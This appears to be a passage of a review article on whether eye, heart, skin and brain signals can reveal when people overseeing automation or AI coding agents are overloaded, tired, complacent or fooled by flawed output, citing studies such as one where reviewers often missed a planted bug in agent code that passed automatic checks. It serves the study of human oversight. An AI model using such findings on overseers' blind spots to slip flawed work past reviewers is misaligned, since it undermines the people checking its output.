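# Can physiological and expressive signals from overseers reveal when they are being deceived or overloaded?

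## What can be measured in an overseer, and how is a mental state inferred from it?

An overseer is a person who monitors or checks the work of an automated system and can step in or reject it. Examples include pilots watching an autopilot, operators in a control room, and programmers reviewing code from an AI agent. Overseers can do this job badly without noticing. They get tired, have too much to watch, stop checking a machine that is usually right, or accept a wrong answer. Psychologists and engineers have tried to detect such states from physiological signals (measured bodily processes, such as pupil size or heart rhythm) and expressive signals (visible or audible behaviour, such as facial movement or tone of voice).

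In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed short Python tasks with an AI coding agent while wearing glasses that tracked their gaze and a watch that recorded their heartbeat. In one task, the agent wrote code to keep a running total of a member's charges. The code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them, but it still passed the automatic checks. Anyone who tested one charge plus an equal refund would have seen a balance that was not zero. Participants fixed this bug about three quarters of the time. A participant who did not fix it might skim the code, run the supplied example, see the checks pass and hand the work over.

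The recordings of that reviewer show where their eyes rested and when their heart beat. An analyst might hope to infer from them that the reviewer was exhausted, trusted the agent too much, or was fooled by this particular piece of code. Evidence for one of these conclusions is not necessarily evidence for another.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as people deliberately monitoring an AI system's operation and output, and intervening when needed. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight for high-risk systems. Scalable oversight is a family of methods meant to let people judge AI outputs reliably even when the outputs are too hard or too many to check unaided, but these methods still rely on human judgement somewhere. A second AI may criticise the first one's work, or a person may judge a large task in small pieces, but somebody has to decide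 which criticism or which piece is right, and developers can use those decisions to train further systems.

Asking reviewers is simpler than measuring bodily signals, but reviewers can be confident when they are wrong. In the coding experiment, participants missed a hidden bug 43 times, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. *Multimodal Physiological and Behavioral Measures to Estimate Human States and Decisions* (Neubauer, Schaefer and colleagues, 2020), a US Army Research Laboratory report, adds that questionnaires usually come after the moment of interest and depend on memory. Monitoring performance reveals a problem only after performance has worsened. Bodily signals are appealing because they are continuous and might change earlier.

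### The sensors

**Gaze.** People see sharply only through the fovea, a small patch of the retina, so they move their eyes several times a second to bring new things onto it (Hessels, Nuthmann and colleagues, 2024, *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 1*). The jumps, called saccades, last roughly 10 to 100 milliseconds. The pauses between them, called fixations, last about 180 to 300 milliseconds (Martinez-Marquez, Pingali and colleagues, 2021, *Application of Eye Tracking Technology in Aviation, Maritime, and Construction Industries*). At the most basic level, a gaze recording therefore shows precisely how long the eyes were on a given line of code. But attention can shift without the eyes moving, and gaze also depends on layout, task and training. Commercial pilots look more at the instrument panel and military pilots look more out of the window, so judging one group by the other's norm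 would lead to errors.

Looking at evidence also doesn't mean understanding it. Five times in the coding experiment, participants ran a test whose output exposed the bug but didn't understand what the output meant. An eye tracker would presumably have recorded them looking at it. *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content* (Resulbegoviq, Hlebec and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 23 studies and found no gaze pattern that held across text, images and video.

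**Pupil.** A ring-shaped muscle narrows the pupil, controlled by parasympathetic nerves that dominate at rest. Radial muscle fibres widen it, controlled by sympathetic nerves that become active in arousal. According to *Pupillometry* (Mathôt, 2018), the pupil narrows in response to light or when a person focuses on something near, and widens with arousal or mental effort. The widening involves the locus coeruleus, a cluster of cells in the brainstem that is most active when a person is alert. The widening peaks between half a second and two seconds after an event, according to *Pupillary dynamics during hands-off L2 driving and transitions of control* (2026). That is fast enough to connect it with a particular warning or paragraph.

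Light, however, affects pupil size much more than mental effort does. *No supplementary evidence of attention to a spatial cue* (2018) gives an average pupil diameter of about 3 millimetres. A change in illumination can more than double it, while cognitive causes increase it by only about half a millimetre. When a reviewer switches from a dark code editor to a white web page, the change in light can completely mask the effect of effort. Neubauer and colleagues knew of no accepted model that could subtract the effect of light in real scenes. Even in steady light, pupil size is an imprecise measure of brain activity. In *Limitations of pupil diameter as a proxy for modes of locus coeruleus*, Thompson, Joshi and Gold (2026) recorded from awake monkeys and found that the relation between baseline and evoked pupil size did not predict the relation between baseline and evoked activity in the locus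 coeruleus.

**Blinks and eyelids.** Eyelids droop as people grow drowsy. The usual measure, PERCLOS, is the share of time the eyes are more than 80 per cent closed. It has to be calculated over a period of recording, so it cannot time a lapse to the second. Martinez-Marquez and colleagues report that blink rate tends to be high when people are tired or their workload is low, but it also varies with mood, tension and task demands.

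**Face.** A facial action unit is a coded movement of one facial muscle group, such as lowering the brow. Trained coders or software can score action units from video, and electrodes on the skin can record muscle activity directly. Expressions last only seconds. A single action unit is weak evidence of a mental state, because the same movement can have several causes. In the scheme that Neubauer and colleagues reproduce, brow lowering is part of the expressions for anger, fear and sadness, and the same muscle also contracts in sun glare.

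**Heart.** The heart has its own pacemaker, which sympathetic nerves speed up and parasympathetic nerves slow down. *Publication guidelines for human heart rate and heart rate variability studies* (Quigley, Gianaros and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a typical 40-year-old at rest. Without any nerve input, the heart would beat every 600 milliseconds, or 100 times a minute. Sympathetic activity shortens the interval by 35 milliseconds and parasympathetic activity lengthens it by 280, which gives 845 milliseconds, or 71 beats a minute. A shorter interval can come from more sympathetic activity, less parasympathetic activity or a mixture of the two, and heart rate alone cannot distinguish between these.

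Heart-rate variability, the variation in the interval between heartbeats, is somewhat informative because its faster component mostly reflects parasympathetic control. Measuring its slower components requires recordings of four minutes or more, which is too long to isolate a reaction to one output. Posture, fitness, age and depth of breathing also affect heart-rate variability.

Heartbeats are easier to time with chest electrodes than with a watch, because the electrodes pick up a sharp electrical spike with every beat. A watch shines light into the skin and estimates the beat from changes in blood volume, which produce a rounder wave that movement easily distorts. Dissanayake and colleagues had to discard the pulse signal from their glasses because it was too noisy, so they relied on the watch.

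**Skin conductance.** Sweat makes skin conduct electricity better. Sympathetic nerves drive the sweat glands, so skin conductance reflects sympathetic arousal more directly than the heart or pupil does. A response starts 1 to 4 seconds after an event and can take several more seconds to fade. Responses also occur without an identifiable event, typically one to three times a minute. If these fall at random, an analyst who inspects the three seconds after each AI output will find one by chance in roughly 5 to 14 per cent of windows. Deep breaths and movement cause further responses. Neubauer and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to tell an attention response from an anxiety or anger response without knowing what the person was exposed to.

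**Brain activity.** Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp, with millisecond timing. Analysts often measure the strength of its rhythms. As a task gets harder, theta rhythms (4 to 8 cycles a second) tend to get stronger and alpha rhythms (8 to 12) tend to weaken. Analysts also compute event-related potentials, the average response that follows an event such as a word appearing. Averaging over many events helps because the signal is tiny next to the noise from blinks, facial muscles, sweat and nearby electrical equipment. The best-known component, the P300, follows an event that is relevant to the person and has their attention. It also changes depending on whether the person is sitting or walking.

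### From a recording to a named state

An analyst has to infer states such as fatigue or trust, because none of these sensors measures them. The analyst first cleans the signal by removing blinks, gaps and obvious movement, then reduces each stretch to features, such as the mean pupil size over ten seconds or the strength of alpha waves over a minute. A program called a classifier learns from labelled examples ("low workload", "high workload") which combinations of features go with which label. It then gives each new stretch of signal a score, and the designer has to choose the score above which the system will display "overloaded".

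The state shown on the display can be no more accurate than the labels in the training data. Brouwer, Zander and colleagues (2015), in *Using neurophysiological signals that reflect cognitive or affective state*, describe three sources of labels: the task people are set, what they report, and how they perform. None of these is the state itself. A hard task may not overload an expert. Self-report is what the signals were supposed to improve on. And people can keep up their performance for a while by working harder, so good results do not rule out strain.

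A classifier will also use anything that differs between the labelled stretches, whether or not it is relevant to the mental state. If experimenters raise workload by putting more objects on a screen, the EEG changes partly because the brain has more to look at. High-frequency EEG near the forehead may separate hard tasks from easy ones because people frown at hard tasks. Brouwer and colleagues accept that such side effects can be useful in a fixed job. For example, an air traffic controller under load talks more and presses more buttons, and EEG will reflect that. However, a microphone and a button counter might work as well, and they would be much cheaper and easier to use.

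Time is an easy confound to overlook. In one experiment, workload changed every two minutes, 24 times in all. Heart rate, averaged over the group, reliably rose with workload, but it was a poor basis for classification because it also fell strongly over the session. A high reading could come from a hard task or from being early in the session. Time can also inflate a classifier's measured accuracy. If an experimenter alternates five-minute blocks of easy and hard work, then randomly splits one-second snippets between training and testing, most test snippets were recorded within seconds of a training snippet and resemble it whatever the workload was.

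So a statistically solid difference between groups of recordings is fairly weak evidence that anyone can build a working detector. Much of the literature reports only the group difference. *A Systematic Literature Review of Operator State Detection using Physiological Measures* (Duffy and Feltman, 2022) found 16 eligible studies of workload, mostly in driving and flight simulators, only two of which built and scored a classifier.

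### Reverse inference

Most experiments induce a mental state, such as anxiety, and measure how the body responds. A monitoring system has to infer the state from the bodily signal, which is called reverse inference. *Inferring Mental States from Brain Data* (Chandler, 2025) illustrates the risk with smiling. People smile when amused, but also in stressful and unpleasant situations, so a smile does not establish amusement. Similarly, if overload and interest each widened the pupil nine times in ten, a wide pupil would give an observer no reason to favour overload over interest, even though overload usually had that effect.

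The same signal can often accompany several different states. A faster heart rate can reflect threat, joy, mental effort or temperature regulation, according to *Toward an Understanding of the Psychological Meaning of Physiological Synchrony* (2026). Pupils widen when people concentrate, lie, learn, or see something they like or dislike, according to a 2019 review, *Cortical modulation of pupillary function*. In their reference tables, Neubauer and colleagues link higher heart-rate variability to both fatigue and emotion regulation, and they list fixations of 150 to 900 milliseconds under both normal cognitive processing and the onset of fatigue.

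The same kind of emotion can also push a signal in opposite directions. Strong fear generally speeds up the heart, while frightening pictures usually slow it down. Brouwer and colleagues explain this difference by noting that these responses prepare the body for action, and a picture calls for attention and stillness rather than flight.

Adding sensors helps when factors other than the mental state affect each signal differently. Light changes pupil size but doesn't affect the sweat glands, so dilation together with a skin response is better evidence of arousal than dilation alone. The combination still only indicates arousal, which can accompany overload, anger or delight. Narrowing the possible explanations probably helps more. If a reviewer sits still in constant light, and the only question is whether this half hour was harder than the last, most other explanations can be ruled out. Similarly,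 Chandler says that machine learning on brain data has done best when it only has to choose between variants of one mental phenomenon.

### Condition, attitude and error

How much all this matters depends on what is being inferred. An overseer's *condition* is a state such as overload or tiredness. It usually lasts for minutes or hours and affects the body fairly directly, so there is plenty of signal to average. An overseer's *attitude* is their trust or suspicion of the system. It may be easier to see in behaviour, such as how often they look at the instruments that would reveal a failure, and whether it is a fault depends on how reliable the system is. An *error* here is a single case in which the overseer accepted a flawed output.

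Errors are hard to infer from a person's signals because they depend partly on facts outside the person, such as whether the billing code is wrong. Two reviewers, equally rested and equally trusting, might each read a function and approve it without unease, when only one function contains a bug. If the fooled reviewer registered nothing wrong at any level, there is no reason for the two recordings to differ, and a better sensor would not help.

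A detector of missed errors therefore needs other evidence. The person's brain or eyes might react to the flaw without the person becoming aware of it. The person might have skipped part of the check, such as the line of code that handles refunds. Or the person might be in a state, such as fatigue, that makes mistakes more likely in general. Only the unnoticed reaction would be a trace of the deception itself. The other two make an error more likely, but a tired reviewer who approves correct code has made no mistake, and an alert reviewer can still be fooled.

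Dissanayake and colleagues similarly distinguish perceived oversight (how careful and successful people think they were), behavioural oversight (what checking they did) and effective oversight (whether they fixed the bug). In 65 of 71 attempts at a task with a hidden bug, participants did at least one check beyond the compulsory one, but they fixed the bug in only 28.

### How to read a detector's score

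Suppose a detector gives each approval a score from 0 to 100, where a higher score means a missed error is more likely. The overseer missed an error in four approvals, which scored 90, 70, 60 and 15. Five others were sound and scored 80, 50, 40, 20 and 10. The designer sets the alarm to go off above 55.

*Sensitivity* is the share of real cases that raise an alarm, here three out of four, or 75 per cent. *Specificity* is the share of non-cases that do not raise one, here four out of five, or 80 per cent. Moving the threshold to improve one tends to worsen the other. To catch the missed error that scored 15, the designer would have to lower the threshold so far that four of the five sound approvals also set off the alarm, and specificity would drop to 20 per cent. The tolerable trade-off depends heavily on how rare missed errors are.

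*AUC* (area under the curve) describes the detector without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen real case scores higher than a randomly chosen non-case. The example has 4 × 5 = 20 pairs of a real case and a non-case, and the missed error scores higher in 14 of them, so the AUC is 0.70. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

All of these numbers depend on whose data was used to train the detector. In a *cross-person test*, researchers test the detector on people whose data was left out of training. With 36 participants, they might train on 35, test on the remaining one, and repeat until everyone has been left out once. Without this step, a detector can score well just by telling participants apart. Suppose a participant with a slow pulse missed both hidden bugs and a participant with a fast pulse caught both. A detector trained on some of their data can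 learn that a slow pulse goes with a miss, and it will then do well on the rest of their data.

A detector that fails a cross-person test could still work when fitted to one person. Brouwer and colleagues mention evidence that the EEG pattern of high workload differs between people but stays consistent within each of them. Fitting a detector to each person requires labelled examples from every new overseer. For workload, collecting them takes about an hour of easy and hard tasks. For missed errors, somebody would have to plant flaws in the overseer's work and see which ones the overseer misses.

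## Can signals show that an operator is overloaded or tired?

Overload and tiredness should be among the easiest states to detect from a signal because they last. Mental workload is the share of a person's limited mental capacity that a task takes up, and overload is demand beyond that capacity. Experiments in simulated control rooms, cockpits and cars usually find some difference between average recordings under high and low load. Telling whether a particular operator is overloaded at a given moment is much harder. Tiredness is easier to detect than overload, at least once it is severe.

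### Why effort changes the signals

Mental effort raises arousal, which shifts the balance between the sympathetic and parasympathetic nerves that control the pupil and the heart. *Vigilance Decrement Measurement, Prediction, and Intervention Design in Safety-Critical Environments* (Prendez, 2026) traces this shift to the locus coeruleus, a brainstem cluster involved in pupil widening. As the locus coeruleus becomes more active, it raises the level of norepinephrine, a chemical messenger that inhibits parasympathetic activity. As a result, the pupils widen, the heart speeds up and the person blinks less.

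Heart-rate variability usually falls for the same reason. At rest, the parasympathetic signal to the heart strengthens and weakens with every breath, so the time between beats varies. When effort suppresses this signal, the intervals become more even.

The usual explanation for the EEG changes is that different parts of the cortex become busy. Theta rhythms over the front of the head get stronger when people have to hold several things in mind and switch between them, which relies on frontal brain areas. Alpha rhythms over the parietal area, towards the back of the head, come from large groups of neurons firing in step. When those neurons process what is on the screen, they fall out of step and the rhythm weakens. The two changes don't always occur together. *MATB for assessing different mental workload levels*, a review of experiments with a standard multitasking test, lists one in which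 frontal theta changed with workload but parietal alpha did not.

All of these signals follow a person's effort rather than the difficulty of the task. In memory tests, people's pupils widen with each extra digit they have to remember, up to roughly the number they can hold. Beyond that the widening levels off, and it can reverse if the list is far too long. When people give up, they stop making the effort that widened their pupils, and their heart-rate variability and frontal theta should also drift back towards resting values.

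An operator who is comfortably handling three alarms may show much the same signals as one who has stopped trying to handle twelve, so an overload detector could miss the overloaded operator. A designer could look for a drop in effort while the number of alarms keeps rising, but that requires recording the task as well as the operator's signals.

### Refinery operators, volunteers and pilots

Noah and Rothrock, in *Using eye tracking for live measures of workload*, recruited 48 control-room operators from an oil refinery. Each operator watched a simulated crude-oil process on two screens and clicked on any gauge that changed state, while managing a second task of constant difficulty on a third screen. Each completed two nine-minute scenarios, one with about 28 abnormal events and one with about 47. Half the operators started with the quieter scenario.

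The operators' average pupil size was larger in the busier scenario from beginning to end. Their workload ratings on the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a widely used questionnaire with six scales, did not differ between the two scenarios. Noah and Rothrock conclude that pupil size is the more sensitive measure.

That conclusion is probably too strong. Their test of the ratings compared people, but their test of pupil size compared two group-average curves and counted several hundred moments along them as separate observations. Pupil size changes little from one second to the next, so even a small gap between two such curves will come out as highly significant.

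Pupils were also larger in whichever scenario came first, and on the same statistical test this effect was stronger than the effect of the extra events. A supervisor therefore could not have told from a wide pupil whether the process was busy or just unfamiliar. Noah and Rothrock did not build a classifier, so the experiment gives no accuracy for individual operators, whether or not they are new to the system. Like most workload experiments, it compared more work with less work, so it does not show that 47 events in nine minutes were more than the operators could manage.

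In *Determining Event Times From Complex Control Room Data Using Physiological Indicators*, Eadie (2021) built a detector for the timing of events. Thirty volunteers from around Reading, England, used a mouse to guide aircraft to landing zones on a screen. From time to time, traffic surged, a cloud hid part of the screen for 30 seconds, an aircraft came in too fast, or an aircraft ignored the controls. Eadie wanted to find these abnormal events from the volunteers' physiological signals alone, so that nobody would have to label the recordings by hand.

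The method counted a peak in a person's pupil recording as an event if it stood out far enough from the signal around it. Eadie set the threshold for each person using ten minutes of their data, then tested it on another ten minutes from the same run and ten minutes from the same person on a different day. Eadie did not test whether a threshold set on one person's data worked for another person.

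Pupil size detected 91.5 per cent of the traffic surges and clouds, 78 per cent of the unresponsive aircraft and 55 per cent of the speeding ones. Heart-rate variability detected 82 per cent of the long events but only 29.5 per cent of the short ones, as expected from a measure that needs many heartbeats. Results varied a lot between people. On the first test, pupil size detected all the events with no false alarms for one volunteer, but for another it detected one event in four, and four of the five alarms were false.

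Mouse speed did about as well as pupil size. On the F1 score, which combines the share of events found with the share of alarms that were correct, mouse speed averaged 70.5 per cent and pupil size 67 per cent. A traffic surge forces people to move the mouse faster, so the mouse result is not evidence about anyone's mental state. But a cheap activity log may do as well as the sensor, as with the button presses that Brouwer and colleagues mention.

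The most impressive accuracy figures come from *On Error Classification from Physiological Signals within Airborne Environment* (McGuire and Moshfeghi, 2025), which recorded physiological signals from nine commercial pilots as they worked on a tablet. The pilots tracked convoys from radio messages, classified targets on the ground and acknowledged warnings within five seconds, while the tablet logged every mistake. They did this in a laboratory and in an aircraft flown by another pilot, both in level flight and in three-minute spirals that doubled the force of gravity on their bodies.

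McGuire and Moshfeghi trained classifiers to sort one-second windows into errors and non-errors. They varied task difficulty to provoke mistakes but did not classify workload. In flight, the classifier was right 87.83 per cent of the time with EEG, 82.50 per cent with eye tracking and 51.50 per cent with the heart signal. Half the windows contained errors, so guessing would have been right 50 per cent of the time.

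In a cross-person test, accuracy in flight fell only slightly, to 86.80 per cent for EEG and 81.57 per cent for eye tracking. The eye-tracking figure deserves little weight because only four pilots could wear the tracking glasses, so each classifier learned from three people.

The EEG result is surprisingly good for a vibrating aircraft and unfamiliar pilots. However, pilots made more mistakes in the harder blocks, and McGuire and Moshfeghi drew the error-free windows evenly from all conditions. A classifier could therefore beat chance partly by recognising a hard block, or the movements and screen activity that go with one. It's unclear how much of the accuracy came from this and how much from the brain's reaction to a mistake. Either way, the classifier identified errors after they happened and did not predict them.

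McGuire and Moshfeghi attribute the failure of the heart signal to the physical demands of flying. This can't be the whole explanation, because their figure for the laboratory and the flights combined was also close to chance, at 52.22 per cent. A more likely reason is that a one-second window contains only one or two heartbeats. They also tried windows of five to ten seconds, but these are still short for measuring heart-rate variability. The heart signal was a poor marker of individual errors here, but that is little evidence about whether it could track workload over several minutes.

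### Measures that respond to load but disagree

If workload were a single quantity, different measures of it should agree about who is working hardest. *The Psychometrics of Mental Workload* (Matthews, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues, 2015) tested this with 150 people, a far larger sample than in most such studies. Participants operating a simulated unmanned ground vehicle had to watch for threatening people in a video feed, changes to symbols on a map, or both at once. The researchers recorded EEG, heart activity, eye movements, blood flow in the brain and oxygen levels in the frontal cortex, and asked participants to rate their workload.

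Several measures responded to task demands, but not all to the same ones. Eye fixation length and an EEG index distinguished doing one task from doing two. Other measures distinguished the map task from the video task but were worse at showing when someone was doing both.

Matthews and colleagues then looked for a general workload factor, meaning a tendency for people who reacted strongly on one measure to react strongly on the others, but did not find one. Their analysis produced several factors, each tied to a single type of sensor. Random noise does not explain this well, because each measure was reliable on its own. People whose hearts reacted strongly in one scenario tended to react the same way in the others, but this barely predicted how their brains reacted or how they rated the workload. The only hint of a shared response came from the change from low to high workload, where an effort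 factor linked heart-rate variability with oxygen levels in the frontal cortex.

Measures of workload can disagree about which task is hardest, so an engineer who wants to lighten that task might pick a different one depending on the measure. In a simulated nuclear control room, 81 people checked the settings of controls, watched gauges for changes, and operated the controls. They rated the workload highest for watching gauges, but their EEG suggested that this was the least demanding task, and their heart activity and blood flow suggested that checking settings was the most demanding.

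The same signal can even rise in one experiment and fall in another. Duffy and Feltman summarise a driving experiment by Unni and colleagues in which heart-rate variability fell as a memory task got harder, and another by Yang and colleagues in which 10 of 16 measures of it rose with mental demand. This is possibly because people under pressure also try to control their emotions, which can raise heart-rate variability while effort lowers it. If so, a system that treated low variability as a sign of overload would miss people who were struggling to stay calm.

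The measures sometimes agree. *Sensitivity of the Spatial Distribution of Fixations* describes an experiment by Pakarinen and colleagues in which 22 nuclear plant operators dealt with a simulated large-scale accident. Heart rate and heart-rate variability changed with workload, in agreement with the operators' ratings. A major accident presumably affects every measure at once. Milder cases are harder, and they are where an early warning would be most useful.

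This is a problem for any product that displays a single "workload score". Suppose one operator shows a strong EEG reaction and a flat heart signal, and another shows the reverse. Averaging the two signals gives both operators a middling score, even though each has one signal that may be a warning. Using only one signal misses one of the operators. Matthews and colleagues advise caution when using several measures that may not correspond, especially when assessing an individual operator. *Human Mental Workload*, a survey of the field, concludes that no single reliable and valid framework for measuring workload seems to exist yet.

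A more defensible approach is to predict a particular failure in a particular task rather than use a general score. In the data from the ground-vehicle simulation, seven measures together explained about 40 per cent of the differences between people in how well they noticed changes on the map. Adding the bodily signals to the questionnaires improved the prediction by 8 percentage points, while adding the questionnaires to the bodily signals improved it by 20. The signals therefore added information that people did not report, but replacing the questionnaires with sensors would have made the prediction worse.

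### Why severe tiredness is easier to see

Eyelid closure is linked to tiredness much more directly than pupil size is to overload, because a tired operator's eyes close and an operator with closed eyes can't read a display. PERCLOS, the measure of eyelid closure, is usually calculated over one to three minutes of recording, which is acceptable because drowsiness tends to build up over a longer period. An ordinary camera with infrared lighting can record the eyelids, and their movement is large compared with the widening of the pupil during effort, which is about half a millimetre.

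Researchers can also label tiredness more reliably than overload. They can keep people awake all night and be fairly sure they are tired when recorded the next morning, whereas a task that overloads one operator may be routine for another. This may be why fatigue research has come closer to producing working detectors. In Duffy and Feltman's review, five of the eight fatigue studies built a classifier or similar algorithm, compared with two of the sixteen workload studies.

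Results for tiredness detectors vary widely. In a train simulator, Zhang and colleagues reached accuracies of up to 90.7 per cent with EEG from ten people. Hu and colleagues, who used EEG from 40 people in a driving simulator, reported a sensitivity of 62 per cent and a specificity of 74 per cent, so their detector would miss more than a third of tired drivers and raise an alarm for about a quarter of alert ones. Comparing rested people with people who have been up all night also makes tiredness easier to detect than it would be at work, where most tiredness is somewhere in between.

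PERCLOS can also miss fatigue. In another experiment that Duffy and Feltman cover, Jackson and colleagues kept 22 people awake for 24 hours and then tested them in a driving simulator. PERCLOS did not differ reliably from its rested level, but the drivers spent more time in long eyelid closures. Averaging may have hidden some of these closures. In two seconds, a car at 100 kilometres an hour travels more than 50 metres, but one closure of that length adds only about one percentage point to PERCLOS over a three-minute window. Ordinary variation could easily mask that increase.

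Blink rate is a weaker sign of tiredness than how long the eyes stay shut. Ahn and colleagues, also in the review, found no difference in blink rate between people who had slept and people who had stayed up all night. Drowsy people's eyes may also drift slowly from side to side (slow rolling eye movements). These movements can occur while the eyes are open, so a detector that tracks only the eyelids will miss them.

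*Combined eye activity measures accurately estimate changes in sustained visual task performance* (Van Orden, Jung and Makeig, 2000) tested whether such signs could track a person's performance from minute to minute. Participants used a trackball to keep a drifting disk inside a ring for 53 minutes on two days. The distance between the disk and the ring gave a continuous measure of performance. Some participants stopped responding altogether for a minute or two and then recovered, which a rule based only on time spent working would have missed.

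The researchers calculated five eye measures over a one-minute window that moved forward ten seconds at a time: blink duration, blink frequency, fixation duration, fixation frequency and pupil size. The best single predictor was the total time spent in fixations, which fell as performance got worse. Van Orden and colleagues suggest that slow rolling eye movements partly explain the fall, because their software did not count them as fixations. Pupils were usually smaller when people performed badly, but not in everyone.

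The best method, fitted to one of a person's two sessions and tested on the other, gave a correlation of 0.67 between predicted and actual error, so the eye measures accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation in performance. The higher reported correlation of 0.82 came from models that had already trained on data from both days.

The correlation of 0.67 has to be judged against a baseline, because most people get worse over the first few minutes and any two people's curves will therefore look somewhat alike. Van Orden and colleagues set this baseline by comparing each person's predicted performance with other people's actual performance, and concluded that a correlation had to reach 0.64 to be meaningful. The best method, at 0.67, only just reached that threshold, and the two other methods they tested across sessions, at 0.61 and 0.62, did not.

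The larger limitation is that Van Orden and colleagues analyzed only nine of their 29 volunteers. They kept those who had clear lapses in both sessions, since a model can't learn what a lapse looks like from someone who doesn't have any. Most volunteers performed well throughout and were left out, so the experiment doesn't show how often the models would have raised false alarms about people who stayed alert. The researchers also didn't test any model on people whose data it hadn't trained on. The one general model, with a correlation of 0.68, had trained on all nine people.

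### The vigilance decrement

People who aren't short of sleep can also get worse at detecting rare events the longer they watch for them. This is called the vigilance decrement. Norman Mackworth described it in 1948, and psychologists still disagree about whether it comes mainly from exhausting a limited capacity for attention or from boredom and mind-wandering. It can begin quickly. In the tracking experiment, average error among the nine people who had lapses rose for the first 11 minutes and then levelled off.

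In *Physiological Markers of Vigilance Variation in a Supervisory Task*, Maille, Salomone and colleagues (2022) looked for bodily signs of the vigilance decrement in a task close to real oversight. Nine people supervised a simulated autopilot for 48 minutes, during which 16 alarms appeared. PERCLOS and heart-rate variability rose over the session. Alpha rhythms got slightly stronger, but the change was not statistically reliable. Participants said they felt more tired afterwards.

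Maille and colleagues could not relate these changes to how well people supervised the autopilot. The recordings therefore show how the body changes during a long watch, but not whether people whose eyelids drooped missed more. Heart-rate variability also rose in the two blocks with frequent alarms and fell in the quiet block between them, which is the opposite of what we would expect if alarms demand effort.

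A separate group of eight people did a simple reaction-time test for half an hour. Higher PERCLOS and higher heart-rate variability went with slower reactions, even though the group did not slow down significantly over the half hour. Stronger alpha also went with slower reactions, but the correlation was only 0.07, which is far too weak for judging a person's alertness at any one moment. Blink frequency was not related to reaction speed or to time spent on the test.

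Prendez studied a task closer to reviewing documents, in which participants read electrocardiograms, which are printed traces of the heart's electrical activity. Heart rate, skin conductance, skin temperature and eye movements all helped to predict vigilance. Information that could be collected without sensors during the task, such as how people had slept and the conditions in the room, also helped. The best predictions combined both kinds of information. However, the models predicted how quickly people responded, which doesn't show whether they noticed abnormal traces.

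### When there is too little to do

Underload, or having too little to do to hold one's attention, makes these states harder to separate. The signs of effort and the signs of drowsiness mostly go in opposite directions:

| Signal | More effort | Drowsiness with the eyes open |
|---|---|---|
| Pupil | Wider | Usually narrower |
| Heart-rate variability | Usually lower | Usually higher |
| Theta rhythms | Stronger at the front of the head | Stronger, often more widely |
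| Alpha rhythms | Weaker | Stronger |
| Eyelids | Fewer blinks | Longer closures |

An underloaded operator makes little effort and becomes less aroused, so most of their signals resemble those in the right-hand column. Maille and colleagues designed their autopilot task to include periods of underload, so the rise in PERCLOS and heart-rate variability could reflect boredom, tiredness or both. The remedy depends on which it is, since a bored operator may recover as soon as they have something to do, while a sleepy one needs rest.

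Underload can resemble overload. An operator who has given up under a flood of alarms and one who has seen no alarm for an hour have both stopped making an effort, so both may have narrow pupils and miss the next event. Staying attentive to a dull display is also hard work, so a bored operator who is trying not to drift off may show signs of effort and describe the job as demanding, as an overloaded operator might.

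Theta is particularly ambiguous because it gets stronger with both effort and drowsiness. Comparing it with alpha helps, since effort strengthens theta and weakens alpha. *Cognitive tasks and combined statistical methods* cites work by Raufi and Longo in which the ratio between alpha and theta distinguished self-reported levels of workload. But the same article warns that bodily measures of workload may also reflect stress or mental fatigue. The simplest way to tell underload from overload is probably to count the alarms, which would show whether an operator's pupils narrowed during a quiet hour or an emergency.

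### At a reviewer's desk

People who review AI outputs have much in common with these operators. They sit at a screen for long periods, most of what they see is acceptable, and the flaws they are looking for may be rare. Sitting still also makes measurement easier than it is in an aircraft. *Measuring mental workload in assistive wearable devices*, a review, notes that physical effort can hide mental workload or be mistaken for it, as when squatting raised people's heart rate. Desk work involves less physical effort, and the room's lighting can stay constant, although bright and dark pages will still affect the pupil.

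Signs of severe tiredness should therefore carry over fairly well. Eyelids droop in much the same way whether a person is watching a road or reading code. Fixation time might even be easier to interpret at a desk, because a page of text doesn't move unless the reader scrolls. In the tracking experiment, following the moving disk may also have reduced the recorded fixation time.

Overload is less likely to carry over, because a reviewer usually has more control over the pace. In the refinery and air-traffic simulations, events arrived whether or not the operator was ready. A reviewer with 600 lines of code to check before a deadline can read more slowly and finish late, or skim to finish on time. Skimming takes less effort, so the reviewer's signals might look relaxed when the checking is worst.

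Checking whether a detector worked would also be harder. Eadie could see from the screen recording when each aircraft appeared, and Van Orden and colleagues knew every ten seconds how far the disk was from the ring. Nobody has a similar running record of how well a reviewer is reading. A difficult passage has no obvious starting time, different reviewers find different passages difficult, and a missed flaw may be discovered months later or not at all. An employer could insert short reaction-time tests into the working day, but those would measure only alertness.

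## Can eye movements show that an operator has stopped checking the automation?

Even a rested operator with time to spare can miss a failure, because there is little reason to keep checking a machine that is nearly always right. Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants, so that its failures go unnoticed. Eye tracking seems well suited to detecting complacency, because an operator who hasn't looked at a display for twenty minutes almost certainly hasn't been monitoring it.

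Complacency overlaps with automation bias, which means following a machine's advice instead of looking for evidence oneself. A pilot shows complacency by doing paperwork and not looking at the airspeed while the autopilot lets it fall. A pilot shows automation bias by accepting a flight computer's recommended route without looking at the weather radar. These leave different gaps in a gaze recording, because the complacent pilot isn't looking at the automated process, while the biased pilot may be looking closely at the machine's advice but neglecting the independent evidence.

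Complacency also differs from trust, which is reasonable when the machine is reliable. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, note that other work can draw people's attention away from monitoring even when they have little trust in the system. According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated task for the operator's attention. In one experiment that Merritt and colleagues describe, operators with several tasks were most complacent about aids with high and constant reliability. When they had only one task, reliability made no difference to their complacency.

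### How much checking is enough?

Researchers have often inferred complacency when an operator misses an automation failure or responds to it slowly. Merritt and colleagues consider this somewhat circular, because complacency is supposed to explain the miss or delay. This method can also misjudge individuals, since a careful operator may happen to look away just before a failure, and an operator who never checks may work a shift in which nothing fails.

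The alternative is to compare how often someone checks with how often they should. The right rate depends on how often the system fails, how serious an unnoticed failure would be, and what the operator gives up to check.

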